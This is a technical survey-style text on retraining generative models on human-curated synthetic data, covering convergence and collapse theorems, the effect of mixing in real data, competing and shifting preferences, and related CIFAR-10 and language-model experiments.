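By Theorem 2.1, if the first model has a positive probability of producing outputs with the top reward r*, then p_t converges to the first model restricted to those outputs, with their probabilities scaled up to add to one. The proportions within this top group never change, because all its members have the same multiplier. Suppose the first model makes 9% red sunsets, 1% golden ones and 90% other pictures, and selectors like both kinds of sunset equally and better than everything else. In the limit, the model makes 90% red sunsets and 10% golden ones. The KL divergence of this limit from p_t is −ln of the top group's current share. In the example with A and B and many candidates, it falls from 2.3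 to 0.009 in ten rounds.

A model's outputs can remain varied even when the reward variance goes to zero. Ferbach and colleagues showed this by training a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, four of which had the same top reward. The retraining loop converged to those four clusters, so the reward variance vanished while the points remained spread over the plane.

Exact ties are unlikely among real images, and the limit is very sensitive to small differences in reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* proves that the outcome of a curated-only loop is unstable under bounded changes to the reward. Suppose A and B are equally common and equally liked, so the model keeps making half of each. If A's reward rises by 0.01, the limit becomes 100% A. But even with many candidates, A's share is only 52% after ten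 rounds and 73% after a hundred. Over ten or twenty rounds, large differences in reward matter much more than exactly where the reward is highest.

All of this assumes one fixed reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that with several competing rewards, the model can keep more than one kind of output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that if users' tastes adapt to what they see, whichever output has an early advantage can take over.

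### Selection cannot supply what the first model lacks

Selection only multiplies probabilities, so it can never produce an output that has zero probability under the first model. The ceiling r* is therefore the best the first model can produce, which may be well below what people want.

If users would like watercolours best but the first model can't make them, the loop will settle on whatever users like best among the pictures it can make. Average reward will still rise every round, so a developer who looks only at the reward curve won't see that anything is missing. Another developer with the same users but a different first model could end up with completely different pictures.

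Rare outputs also spread slowly. H is always below K, so t rounds can raise a probability by a factor of at most K^t. If the first model produces an output once in a million draws, pairwise selection needs at least 19 rounds to bring it to half of all output, however strongly people prefer it. With four candidates, selection needs at least ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as regularisation because it stops the model from moving too far in one round.

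### How well the assumptions hold

The proofs assume that the model can represent any distribution, that training finds the best fit, and that each round has unlimited data, none of which is true of any real retraining loop.

With finite samples, chance can eliminate the output people like best. Suppose that output, A, has weight 2 against 1 for everything else, but makes up only one in 10,000 of the first model's outputs. The selector sees many candidates at a time, and the developer keeps 2,500 choices. Selection doubles A's share to two in 10,000, so the training set contains half a copy of A on average. There is a 61% chance that it contains none, in which case a learner that exactly reproduces its data never makes A again. The loop then settles on something people like less, whereas under Theorem 2.1 A would take over.

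Finite samples also disturb the proportions within the top group. Equally liked outputs have the same multiplier, so their shares drift at random until only one output remains. With 2,500 samples per round, it takes thousands of rounds for one of two equally common outputs to disappear, so this drift matters less in practice than losing rare favourites. Researchers have not yet included these effects in the general theory. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), which extends the analysis to several interacting models, lists the lack of a finite-sample error analysis among its limitations.

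The assumption that training reproduces the data exactly can make selection look weaker than it is. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be r(x) = x, so that selectors prefer larger numbers. With many candidates, a round of selection multiplies the density by e^x and rescales it, which gives another bell curve with the same variance and a mean 1 higher. After ten rounds the mean is 10, but the variance is still 1 because this reward has no upper bound and Lemma 2.2 does not apply.

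The first model would produce a number above 10 about once in 10^23 draws, so no selector could have found one in its output. The loop reaches such numbers because the developer fits a bell curve in every round, and the fitted curve extends beyond the numbers in the sample. A model that generalises in this way can reach outputs that the first model would never produce in practice. Neural networks also generalise, but the theorems don't cover how far they can go beyond the first model or whether the new outputs would be good. The strict rule that selection adds nothing new applies to a learner that only reproduces what it has seen.

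### Experiments with selected images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They started with an image generator trained on the real photographs. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 using the choice rule, and fine-tuned the generator on those. The reward came from an image classifier with 92% accuracy rather than from people. The classifier gives each image a probability of belonging to each class.

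In the first experiment, the reward was five times the probability that the image showed an aeroplane, an arbitrarily chosen class. Over ten rounds the average reward rose steadily and the generator collapsed to making aeroplanes. Wei and Zhang later saw the same kind of drift on CIFAR-10 in their loop without an attacker, where aeroplanes were again the most preferred class.

This illustrates the theory well but isn't a demanding test of it. An image that the classifier is sure is an aeroplane has e^5 (about 148) times the selection weight of one that it is sure is something else. With a preference that strong, aeroplanes should dominate within a few rounds even if training is far from perfect.

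The second, more informative experiment ran for 20 rounds. The reward was now 15 times the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any class. Average confidence rose, but the classes became more and more unequal, even though the reward didn't depend on which class that was and might have been expected to favour clear pictures of all of them.

The likely reason is that some classes are easier for the classifier than others. With a factor of 15, an average confidence gap of 0.046 between two classes gives them selection weights of about 2 to 1, as in the example with A and B. If the classifier gives slightly higher confidence to ships than to birds, a selector who only wants clear pictures will gradually remove the birds.

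Random drift can't explain much of this imbalance. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and got similar curves. With 2,500 images per round, sampling noise would typically move a class's 10% share by only about three percentage points over 20 rounds, and the direction would vary between runs.

In both experiments, image quality also improved while diversity fell. The images became more realistic, as measured by precision, but FID rose sharply, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the unequal classes. A developer who tracked only FID might conclude that the images were getting worse, when the main problem was that the generator made too many of one kind.

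The theory assumes that each model fits the selected data perfectly, but training from scratch would have taken 20 hours per round on a high-end GPU, so the experiment used fine-tuning instead. Each round passed a million images through the generator, or about 400 passes over each selected image. Fine-tuning also started from parameters that already worked well, which tends to keep a loop stable, but the drift still occurred.

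### Bias can grow without any preferences

Neither CIFAR-10 experiment included a loop without selection for comparison. This hardly matters in the aeroplane experiment, because the generator collapsed to the class that the reward favoured. In the confidence experiment, systematic training errors could have caused part of the imbalance, since they can make classes unequal even without selection.

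In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied loops of this kind by training chains of generators, each on the output of the previous one. They also trained a classifier on each generator's images, using labels from the previous classifier. They used two datasets of coloured digits and two of face photographs, and tracked how well the models represented and served different groups.

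On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the share of the less common gender fell to 0% within ten generations. The classifiers that predicted whether people had labelled a face as attractive lost 15% of their accuracy. The 0% figure is somewhat uncertain because a classifier counted the groups, and such counts become less reliable as the images deteriorate.

The group or class that takes over can be hard to predict. In one set of digits, the images gradually came to resemble an 8, so the class of digits from 5 to 9 came to dominate while the two colour groups stayed balanced. In the other set, one colour group also took over. On FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race and gender, the images deteriorated badly, but neither gender nor any one group took over. When people select the outputs, their preferences give some indication of how the model will change.

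These losses can go unnoticed when each model is checked only against the one before it. Wyllie and colleagues also ran a simpler chain in which only the classifiers changed. Each new classifier seemed almost 100% accurate when scored against the previous classifier's labels, but accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations when measured against the original labels.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. The theory of curated loops assumes they do, so all the change it predicts comes from selection. In a real loop, training errors can add to that change or counteract it.

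Bias can also grow during repeated retraining. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models repeatedly trained on synthetic text based on a dataset of biographies. Differences between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of collapse appeared, even while perplexity was improving.

Selection can instead keep groups in balance. For each training batch, Wyllie and colleagues drew more examples than they needed, usually 25% more, and chose among them to make the number from each combination of group and label as equal as possible. Applying this method to the generators preserved balance better on all four datasets than applying it only to the classifiers, but it reduced accuracy on some of them. On FairFace, the generators produced too few faces from the smallest groups to fill those groups' quotas, and large differences between races remained.

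## What changes when real data is added to a curated loop?

In a loop that trains only on selected output, even a slight preference compounds until the less-liked outputs are gone. Reference data limits this because selection never acts on it. With a synthetic share of η, the update is the mixture introduced earlier:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H(x).

The second term carries over the accumulated effect of selection, shrunk by a factor of η. Mixing in real data can't bring the model back to the real distribution, as it does in an uncurated loop with unlimited data, because selection would push even a perfect model of the real data away again in the next round. The model ends up somewhere between the reference and the outputs the selectors prefer most.

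Under this update, every model after the first includes the whole reference distribution with weight 1 − η, so no output's share can fall below 1 − η times its share of the reference. For the same reason, the total variation distance between the model and the reference never exceeds η. If 80% of the training data is real photographs and 10% of those show birds, at least 8% of the model's output will show birds, regardless of the selectors' preferences.

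The floor also preserves unwanted outputs. If 10% of the reference images are blurred and η = 0.5, at least 5% of the model's images will be blurred, even if no selector ever picks a blurred one.

### How much the reward rises

Theorem 2.3 of Ferbach and colleagues says that selection still pays off in a mixed loop. If the first model equals the reference, then in every later round

E_t[e^r] ≥ E_ref[e^r] + η(1 − η)² · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[e^r] / e^{r*}.

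Let D_t be the amount by which the model's average weight exceeds the reference's. Selection adds a gain G_t, and mixing in reference data then shrinks the total by a factor η, so D_{t+1} = η(D_t + G_t). Because G_t is never negative, the average never falls below its starting level. In a curated-only loop, the gains die out because the variance of the weights goes to zero. With mixing, the reference data restores some variance every round, so selection can keep producing gains.

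The theorem holds for any K and any η between 0 and 1. As in the curated-only loop, the result carries over from e^r to the reward, so the average reward never falls below its starting level either.

The guaranteed gain is small. For example, suppose outputs A and B have weights 2 and 1, the reference contains 10% of A, there are very many candidates, and η = 0.5. The average weight starts at 1.1, and the theorem guarantees at least 1.106, but it actually settles at 1.25. The guarantee also peaks at η = 1/3 and then shrinks, although more curated data raises the reward further. It shrinks because the theorem uses a cautious estimate of the variance. Hongru Zhao, Jinwen Fu and Tuan Pham, who wrote *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, use a better estimate for the case of very many candidates. Their long-run guarantee grows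 with η and is 1.1225 in this example.

### How far the model can move from the reference

Theorem 2.4 of Ferbach and colleagues limits the KL divergence of the model from the reference, again starting from p_0 = p_ref. It requires η < 1/K, which they write as λ < 1/(K − 1). The proof needs only the fact that H is at most K. Let

M = (1 − η)/(1 − ηK).

We want to show that no output ever becomes more than M times as common as it is in the reference. This is true at the start, because M is at least 1. If it is true in round t, then

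p_{t+1}(x) ≤ (1 − η) p_ref(x) + ηK · M p_ref(x) = M p_ref(x),

so it is true in round t + 1 as well. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p_t/p_ref) over the model's outputs, so it is at most ln M.

With K = 4 and η = 0.2, M is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the divergence is at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The true maximum is much lower, about 0.18 nats, because the ratio p_t/p_ref must stay between 0.8 and 4 and average 1 over the reference.

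The limit on individual outputs, by contrast, cannot be improved. Suppose selectors practically always choose a certain picture when they see it, and it makes up one in a million of the reference. With four candidates, selection quadruples its share while it is rare, and mixing with η = 0.2 then reduces that to 0.8 times the original share. The picture would disappear if the reference didn't keep supplying it, and its share settles at four in a million. With η = 0.5, its share doubles every round while it is rare and eventually settles at about 46% of all output.

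A rare output can therefore start to spread on its own once η passes the threshold 1/K, if the preference for it is overwhelming. Weaker preferences require a larger η. An output with twice the weight of every other output has a multiplier of at most 2, so it cannot spread while it is rare unless η is above one half, whatever K is.

Ferbach and colleagues compare the two theorems to the two parts of the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL penalty. The reference can be real data or saved output from the first model. Saved output costs less, but any gaps in the first model then remain in the loop permanently.

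### Where the loop settles

Neither theorem shows that the loop settles down. With very many candidates, however, we can calculate where it comes to rest. H(x) is then w(x)/c, where w(x) = e^r(x) and c is the model's average weight. A model at rest reproduces itself, so p = (1 − η)p_ref + ηp·w/c, and therefore

p(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) / (1 − η w(x)/c),

where c is the value that makes the probabilities add to one. Zhao, Fu and Pham derive this formula, and Wei and colleagues obtain the same one for users whose tastes stay fixed. An output whose weight equals the average c keeps exactly its share of the reference. Outputs with higher weights gain and those with lower weights lose, down to the floor of 1 − η times their reference share.

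In the example with weights 2 and 1, let a be the share of A at rest. The average weight is c = 1 + a. With 10% of A in the reference and η = 0.5, the formula gives

a = 0.05 / (1 − 1/(1 + a)), or a² − 0.05a − 0.05 = 0,

and the positive solution is a = 0.25. To check this, start with a model that produces 25% A. Selection raises A to 0.5/1.25 = 40%, and mixing that half and half with a reference containing 10% gives 25% again. Without reference data, A would take over completely.

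The share of A approaches 25% quickly, rising from 10% to 14% after one round, 23% after five and just under 25% after ten. A first model that produced 90% A would also end at 25%, because the final share depends on the reference, the reward and η, not on the first model.

For other synthetic shares and smaller K, solving for the resting point gives these shares of A:

| Synthetic share η | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | Very many candidates |
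|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| 50% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| 80% | 43% | 58% | 65% |
| 95% | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small amount of reference data therefore prevents total collapse but doesn't keep the model close to the reference. With very many candidates, c must be larger than η times the highest weight, because otherwise the formula would give the best output an infinite or negative probability. So at η = 0.95, A makes up at least 90% of the output even if it makes up only one millionth of the reference.

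RLHF also produces 25% A when its penalty β is about 0.63. The curated-only loop reaches 25% A between its first and second rounds, so a half-synthetic loop that runs forever moves this model about as far as one or two rounds of pure curation. But with more than two levels of reward, the mixed loop and RLHF affect outputs differently. RLHF with a weak penalty can make a disliked output almost vanish, while the floor in the mixed loop prevents this.

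One condition applies to the formula. If the reference has a positive probability of producing the best outputs, a resting point exists for every η below 1. If its outputs can only approach the best, and become rare too quickly as they do, η must stay below a limit smaller than 1. For example, if weights lie between 0 and 1 and the reference density at weight w is 2(1 − w), which falls to zero at w = 1, Zhao, Fu and Pham's condition requires η < 1/2.

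### When convergence is proved

Zhao, Fu and Pham divide curated loops into four regimes, according to whether K, the number of candidates a selector sees, is finite or infinite and whether the developer mixes in reference data. An infinite K represents selectors who see very many candidates.

| Candidates | Synthetic share | Limit | Convergence proved in | Effect of a small change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
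| Finite K | η = 1 | first model restricted to its top-reward outputs | KL divergence | can replace the limit completely |
| Infinite K | η = 1 | the same | KL divergence | can replace the limit completely |
| Finite K | η < 1/K | one resting point, no general formula | total variation, at a geometric rate | at most proportional to the change |
| Infinite K | 0 < η < 1, subject to the condition above | the formula above | Hilbert projective metric | goes to zero with the change |

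The results without reference data extend Theorem 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues and likewise assume that the first model can produce top-reward outputs.

For finite K with reference data, the proof compares two models that go through the same round. Suppose their total variation distance is d. We can pair their draws so that a given draw differs with probability d. A selector who sees K draws from each model then sees some difference with probability at most Kd, so the curated distributions are at most Kd apart. Both models get the same reference data, which reduces the distance to at most ηKd. If η < 1/K, any two models get closer every round and converge to the same distribution. With K = 4 and η = 0.2, the distance shrinks by at least a fifth per round.

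This is the same threshold as in Theorem 2.4, which shows only that the model stays near the reference. The threshold is demanding in practice, since more than 75% of the training data must come from the reference for choices among four images, and more than 90% for choices among ten.

As K grows, the condition allows less synthetic data, yet with infinite K the loop converges at any synthetic share that meets the milder condition. The proof for infinite K works because it uses a different measure of distance, the Hilbert projective metric. To compute it, take the ratio of two models' probabilities for each output, divide the largest ratio by the smallest, and take the logarithm. Selection multiplies both models' probabilities by the same weights, up to a constant factor, so it leaves this distance unchanged. Adding the same reference data to both models then brings the ratios closer together.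 Total variation can rise for a while before it falls, but convergence in the Hilbert metric implies convergence in total variation and KL divergence.

Zhao, Fu and Pham leave open whether a loop with finite K converges when η is 1/K or more. This threshold is probably stricter than necessary, at least in simple cases. With only two kinds of output, the loop converges for every K and every η below 1. The more A the current model produces, the more the next one produces, but with diminishing returns, so the share of A moves steadily towards a single resting point. The table of resting points shows no unusual behaviour at η = 1/K. This argument doesn't extend to many levels of reward, where the loop could in principle behave differently.

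Wei and colleagues proved convergence under a condition that does not involve K. If all rewards lie between −τ and τ, it is enough that

η · 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) < 1.

This helps only when K is large and rewards hardly differ. Even as τ goes to zero and selection stops having any effect, the condition limits η to one sixth. At τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, it allows a synthetic share of about one in a billion.

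### Small changes in the reward

A reward function only estimates what people like, and it will be slightly wrong. Zhao, Fu and Pham study how much a small error matters if it lasts for the whole run. Let s be the largest change to any output's reward, and suppose the first model produces some outputs whose reward is below the top but within s of it. Their Theorem 5.2 says that in a curated-only loop, some change of size s makes the new limit share no outputs with the old one, so the total variation distance between the limits is 1, the largest possible. The proof lowers the reward of the top outputs by s and raises the outputs that were within s of them to the old top reward.

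Suppose a model makes equal numbers of sunsets and harbours, with rewards of 1.000 and 0.995. The curated-only loop ends up producing only sunsets. If the sunset reward drops by 0.01 and the harbour reward rises by 0.005, it ends up with only harbours instead.

The theorem applies only when the highest rewards are nearly tied. If the best output's reward is 0.69 above the next, as when A has twice the weight of B, changing each reward by less than 0.34 cannot change which output ranks first. Near-ties are likely among real images, since a tiny edit to a picture hardly changes how much people like it. But the two limits can then be pictures that people like almost equally, so the average reward may fall very little. The instability matters most when near-tied outputs differ in ways the reward does not measure. With rewards this close, the instability also takes hundreds of rounds to appear.

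Reference data turns this jump into a gradual response. For the same two outputs, with equal shares in the reference, very many candidates and η = 0.5, sunsets settle at 50.1% under the original rewards and at 49.8% after the change. With only 1% reference data, the response is still continuous, but the same change moves sunsets from 62% to 29%.

For finite K and η < 1/K, Zhao, Fu and Pham give an explicit limit that holds in every round. A change of size s moves the model by at most

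s · ηK / (4(1 − ηK))

in total variation. With K = 4, η = 0.2 and s = 0.01, this is one percentage point. At η = 0.24, close to the threshold, it is six points.

The paper calls a loop superaligned if its average weight stays above the starting level and small changes in reward have small effects. People normally use "superalignment" for the much harder problem of keeping AI systems more capable than humans in line with human wishes. A loop can meet the paper's definition while optimising a badly wrong reward, since the definition doesn't require the reward to be good.

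### Experiments with real images in the mix

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 confidence experiment with λ = 1/2, so that real photographs made up two thirds of each round's training data. Average reward rose and then levelled off, while the ten classes kept roughly equal shares. FID changed much less than in the curated-only loop, and precision still rose.

The class shares stay even partly because the photographs contain equal numbers of each class. With perfect training, this would keep every class between 6.7% and 40%. Even a class with twice the selection weight of every other class would settle at only about 16% with very many candidates. The rise in reward is hard to interpret without a run that mixed in unselected images. A classifier tends to be confident about the photographs it trained on, so retraining the generative model on real photographs could have raised the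 reward by itself.

This experiment doesn't test the KL bound either. A synthetic share of one third is below 1/K only if K is 2, and the team generated 20 images for every one it kept, which suggests a larger K. Their test on two crescents of points used pairs (K = 2), but half the data was real, and the bound becomes infinite at that share. After five rounds, both crescents were still there, with more points in the preferred one. Without real data, only the preferred crescent remained.

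We can compare the formula for the resting point with measurements from Wei and colleagues. Their users initially preferred aeroplanes so strongly that a clear picture of one had about 148 times the selection weight of other images. If we ignore a slight drift in tastes during the run, the formula predicts a share of 5% for each of the other nine classes at η = 0.5 and 8% at η = 0.2. After 20 rounds, the measured shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks were 5.9% to 7.7% at η = 0.5 and 9.7% to 11.3% at η = 0.2. These classes therefore fell below their 10% share of the reference at η = 0.5, though less than predicted, and stayed close to 10% at η = 0.2 instead of falling to 8%. One possible reason is that each round consisted of only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on 5,000 images, so the model may never have fully matched the mixture it trained on.

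## What happens when people disagree or their tastes change?

The resting points calculated so far depend on all selectors sharing one fixed reward. Real selectors disagree, and their tastes may shift as they see more of a model's output. Disagreement can keep several kinds of output in a retraining loop that uses no real data, and shifting tastes can make the result depend on which output had an early lead.

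### Two groups of selectors

Falahati and colleagues study a loop that trains only on selected output. Each selection follows reward r_1 with probability q and reward r_2 otherwise. The value of q could reflect the size of a user group, or a developer's decision about how much influence each preference should have. The update averages the two selection multipliers:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [q H_1(x) + (1 − q) H_2(x)].

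If an attacker makes some of the selections, the same equation applies, with the attacker's reward as the second reward. Noisy raters are a different case because they all share a favourite and their choices scatter around it.

Suppose a model makes watercolours and photographs. A fraction q of the selections come from people who give a watercolour W times the weight of a photograph, and the rest come from people with the opposite preference. With very many candidates, the share of watercolours stops changing when their multiplier is 1, which happens at

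a = (q(W + 1) − 1) / (W − 1).

If the formula gives a negative number, watercolours disappear, and if it gives more than 1, they take over. When the watercolour lovers make 30% of the selections, watercolours settle at 30% for W = 100 and at 26% for W = 10, but they disappear for W = 2. A minority keeps its favourite only if q is above 1/(W + 1), so a smaller group needs a stronger preference.

The split is stable because people who love watercolours can still find one among very many candidates when watercolours are rare. With pairs, they usually can't. A watercolour then wins a mixed pair less than half the time whenever q is below one half, and the majority's favourite takes over completely. These are the final shares of watercolours at q = 0.3:

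| Weight of the favourite (W) | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Overwhelming | 0% | 12% | 30% |

When users choose among K candidates, a group needs more than 1/K of the selections to keep its favourite, even if its preferences are overwhelming. With four images, that is a quarter. Falahati and colleagues prove their main theorems for the limit of very many candidates. They show that the multipliers approach their values in this limit as K grows, but their test of different values of K starts at 16, so the results don't carry over to pairwise comparisons, where K is 2.

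### Bounds on the split

For models with many kinds of output, Falahati and colleagues define a favoured region for each of the two rewards, which contains every output that scores within ε of that reward's maximum. They assume that the regions do not overlap, that the first model can produce outputs in both, and that each round multiplies the probability of every output outside them by at most ρ, a fixed number below 1. The probability of producing an output outside both regions then shrinks at least as fast as ρ^t, where t is the number of rounds.

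The last assumption rules out successful compromises. Suppose W is 10 and two equally large groups both give a compromise picture a weight of 6. When watercolours and photographs each make up half of the output, the average weight is 5.5 for both groups. The compromise picture then has a multiplier of 6/5.5, or about 1.09, so it spreads and eventually replaces both favourites. Falahati and colleagues accept that the analysis must then count the compromise as another favoured region.

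With compromises excluded, the remaining question is how the output splits between the regions. This depends on leakage, meaning how much each group's selections also help the other group's region. Suppose that r_1 is at least Δ_1 − ε below its top value everywhere in region 2. An output there then has at most κ_1 = e^{−(Δ_1 − 2ε)} times the r_1 weight of any output in region 1. If region 1 has share a, it receives at least a/(a + κ_1(1 − a)) of the selections that follow r_1. Those selections supply a fraction q of the training data, so at rest

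a ≥ q · a / (a + κ_1(1 − a)).

Rearranging this, and repeating the argument for region 2 with its own leakage κ_2, gives

(q − κ_1)/(1 − κ_1) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ_2).

For q = 0.3 and leakage of 0.1 in both directions, region 1's share must lie between 22% and 33%. The watercolour example with W = 10 has this leakage and settles at 26%. As the regions move further apart, leakage goes to zero and both bounds approach q. If q lies between κ_1 and 1 − κ_2, neither region can disappear, even if the split never settles.

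The bounds don't guarantee variety within a region. Selection continues within each region, so the outputs there can narrow to the best ones. The original proportions within a region stay the same if both rewards are constant across it.

### The bargaining interpretation

Falahati and colleagues interpret the limit q as a fair compromise, using John Nash's bargaining solution. In this solution, two parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. The weighted version raises the two gains to the powers q and 1 − q, which gives one party more influence.

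Let the model produce outputs from region 1 with probability α and from region 2 otherwise. Each group's fallback is a model that makes only the other group's favourites. Average reward rises in a straight line with the share of a group's own region, so the gains are αg_1 and (1 − α)g_2 for some positive numbers g_1 and g_2. The weighted product is

(αg_1)^q · ((1 − α)g_2)^{1−q},

which is largest at α = q.

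g_1 and g_2 only multiply the whole expression by a constant, so the best α is q regardless of how much either group stands to gain. We can therefore conclude little about fairness from this calculation, except that each group gets a share equal to its share of the selections. The calculation also requires well-separated regions with constant rewards, and it compares only mixtures of the two regions.

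If other outputs are possible, the loop can eliminate a compromise that would suit both groups better. With W = 10 and equal groups, suppose a third picture gives each group 60% of its maximum gain in reward. A model that made only this picture would suit both groups better than an even split, which gives each 50%. But the picture's weight is 10^0.6, or about 4, below the average of 5.5, so the loop eliminates it. Selection depends on exponentiated rewards, which favours outputs that one group loves over outputs that both groups like fairly well.

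### Experiments with competing rewards

In simulations with points in a plane, Falahati and colleagues used two rewards that peaked at different places. When the peaks were far apart, the model kept a cluster near each, with sizes close to q and 1 − q. When the peaks were less than about 2 units apart, the clusters merged into one between the peaks. The model could represent two clusters from the tenth round onwards, which made the split easy to maintain.

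They then repeated the CIFAR-10 setup of Ferbach and colleagues for 25 rounds, with each reward favouring one class of image. They measured the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if the model makes only one class and 2.30 if it makes all ten equally often. The entropy was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two rewards of equal influence, and 1.69 with five. FID, where lower is better, was 100 with one reward, 78 with two and 36 with five.

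With unequal influence, however, one class took over almost completely at q = 0.3. The measured entropy was 0.04, whereas a 30:70 split between two classes would give 0.61. The theory for well-separated regions predicts that the minority's favourite keeps about 30%. The difference could be due to a small number of candidates per selection, as in the table above, or to a generator that learns rare classes poorly. At q = 0.4 the entropy was 0.79, so the minority's influence apparently had to pass a threshold before it had much effect.

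Falahati and colleagues also replaced the class rewards with three learned models of image quality. After 25 rounds, FID was between 60 and 72 with one of these rewards, between 52 and 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. Scores on a given reward continued to vary across images mainly when that reward was used to select them.

The experiment closest to commercial practice used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses, which were selected by a helpfulness score, a safety score, or each half the time. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. The mixed policy kept both scores competitive. About 60% of the word pairs in its output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when only one score was used.

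Ferbach and colleagues proved that a curated loop without real data collapses under a single fixed reward, but these results show that a second reward can prevent the collapse. With many candidates, disagreement also counteracts random drift between the two regions, because a group whose favourite has become rare keeps selecting it. But disagreement protects only outputs that some group ranks near the top, whereas real data also protects outputs that nobody selects and corrects training errors that all the selectors overlook.

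### When outputs must pass two selectors

In the loop with two rewards, an output can survive if either group selects it. Products often have a stricter arrangement, in which the company filters the output first and the public chooses from what remains. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, study a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs and retrains on them, and the public then selects from the new model's output. The public's choices join the data for the next round. The paper gives three outcomes:

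- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those favourites survive.
- If they share some favourites, only the shared ones survive.
- If they share none, the owner's favourites survive at first, and the loop then narrows to the ones among them that the public likes best.

Agreement is therefore no protection against collapse here, and partial disagreement makes the surviving set smaller still.

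The update equations don't support Falahati and colleagues' explanation that the third outcome results from the owner's advantage in moving first. If both selections feed into the next round and there are very many candidates, a full cycle multiplies each output's probability by the owner's weight and the public's weight. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the output with the highest sum of rewards wins. Suppose the owner gives picture A a reward of 2 and picture B a reward of 0, while the public gives A 0 and B 3. B wins, although the owner chose first and preferred A. The first two outcomes agree with this calculation, because favourites shared by both sides have the highest sum.

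The experiments are inconclusive. In a simulation with points in a plane, the points ended up in the part of the owner's region that the public liked best, as the paper predicts. But the mirror-image point in the public's region has exactly the same total reward, so a small advantage could have decided the result. In a test with GPT-2, the owner and the public preferred different response lengths, and the model settled at about four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so this result could be either a compromise or a win for the owner.

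The paper also contains an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different favourites, no curation loop based on the choice rule can have all three of these properties:

- outputs that only one side ranks top keep a positive share
- swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged
- the outcome does not depend on the first model

The theorem may hold for loops in which every output must pass both selectors, but it can't hold for all loops based on the choice rule. In the watercolour example with q = 0.5 and very many candidates, the model ends up producing half watercolours and half photographs from any starting mixture that contains both. Swapping the groups changes nothing, so this loop has all three properties.

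### Tastes that follow the model

Selectors may also change their minds. Wei and colleagues point to an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant shifted their own opinions. They model this by describing each output with a list of features φ(x) and the users' tastes with a list of weights w_t. The reward for an output is τ times the inner product of the two lists, so it is high when the output has the features that users currently like. After each round, tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

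w_{t+1} = (1 − β) w_t + β · E_{t+1}[φ(x)].

Under this rule, people come to like whatever they see often. It leaves out boredom, which would push tastes the other way.

How quickly users' tastes adapt can determine which kind of output takes over. Suppose 30% of a model's output is watercolours, the rest is photographs, and each kind has its own feature. Users initially give watercolours a reward that is 0.5 higher, τ is 1, there are very many candidates, and the loop uses no reference data. Watercolours take over if tastes are fixed. They also take over if tastes adapt slowly (β = 0.1), passing half of all output in the second round. If tastes adapt faster (β = 0.5), the watercolours' share peaks at 46% in the third round. By then users have seen so many photographs that they slightly prefer them, and photographs take over.

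Wei and colleagues proved that, in a loop without reference data, any state where the model makes only one output and users' tastes match it is an equilibrium. If no other output has the same features, the loop also returns to this equilibrium from nearby starting points. So if such an output starts far enough ahead, both in the model and in users' tastes, the model converges to making only that output.

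When the features are lists of class probabilities, as in the experiments, the proof requires the output to start with more than seven eighths of the total. The CIFAR-10 experiments started with about 10% aeroplanes, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

In those experiments, the model generated 10,000 images per round. Wei and colleagues selected 5,000 of them using the large-K choice rule with τ = 5, then fine-tuned the model on the selection. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when users initially preferred them instead. With perfect training, the first round alone would have raised the share of aeroplanes to about 94%, so the slow rise probably reflects limited fine-tuning.

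Changing tastes had little to do with this result. The main runs used β = 0.01, so tastes could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. These runs mostly show a nearly fixed preference coming to dominate the output, as Ferbach and colleagues had already found. In a more informative run with β = 0.3, users' tastes first became more even because the model was still making all ten classes, and this evenness weakened the selection. As aeroplanes became more common, tastes moved back towards them and aeroplanes continued to spread, though more slowly than with β = 0.01.

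### How much reference data gives a single outcome

Wei and colleagues also proved that enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point. The model and its users then converge to a single equilibrium from any initial model and any initial tastes. The condition is

η · [2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) + 4τe^{4τ}] < 1.

The first term in the brackets is the one that already applied to fixed tastes, and the second accounts for changing tastes.

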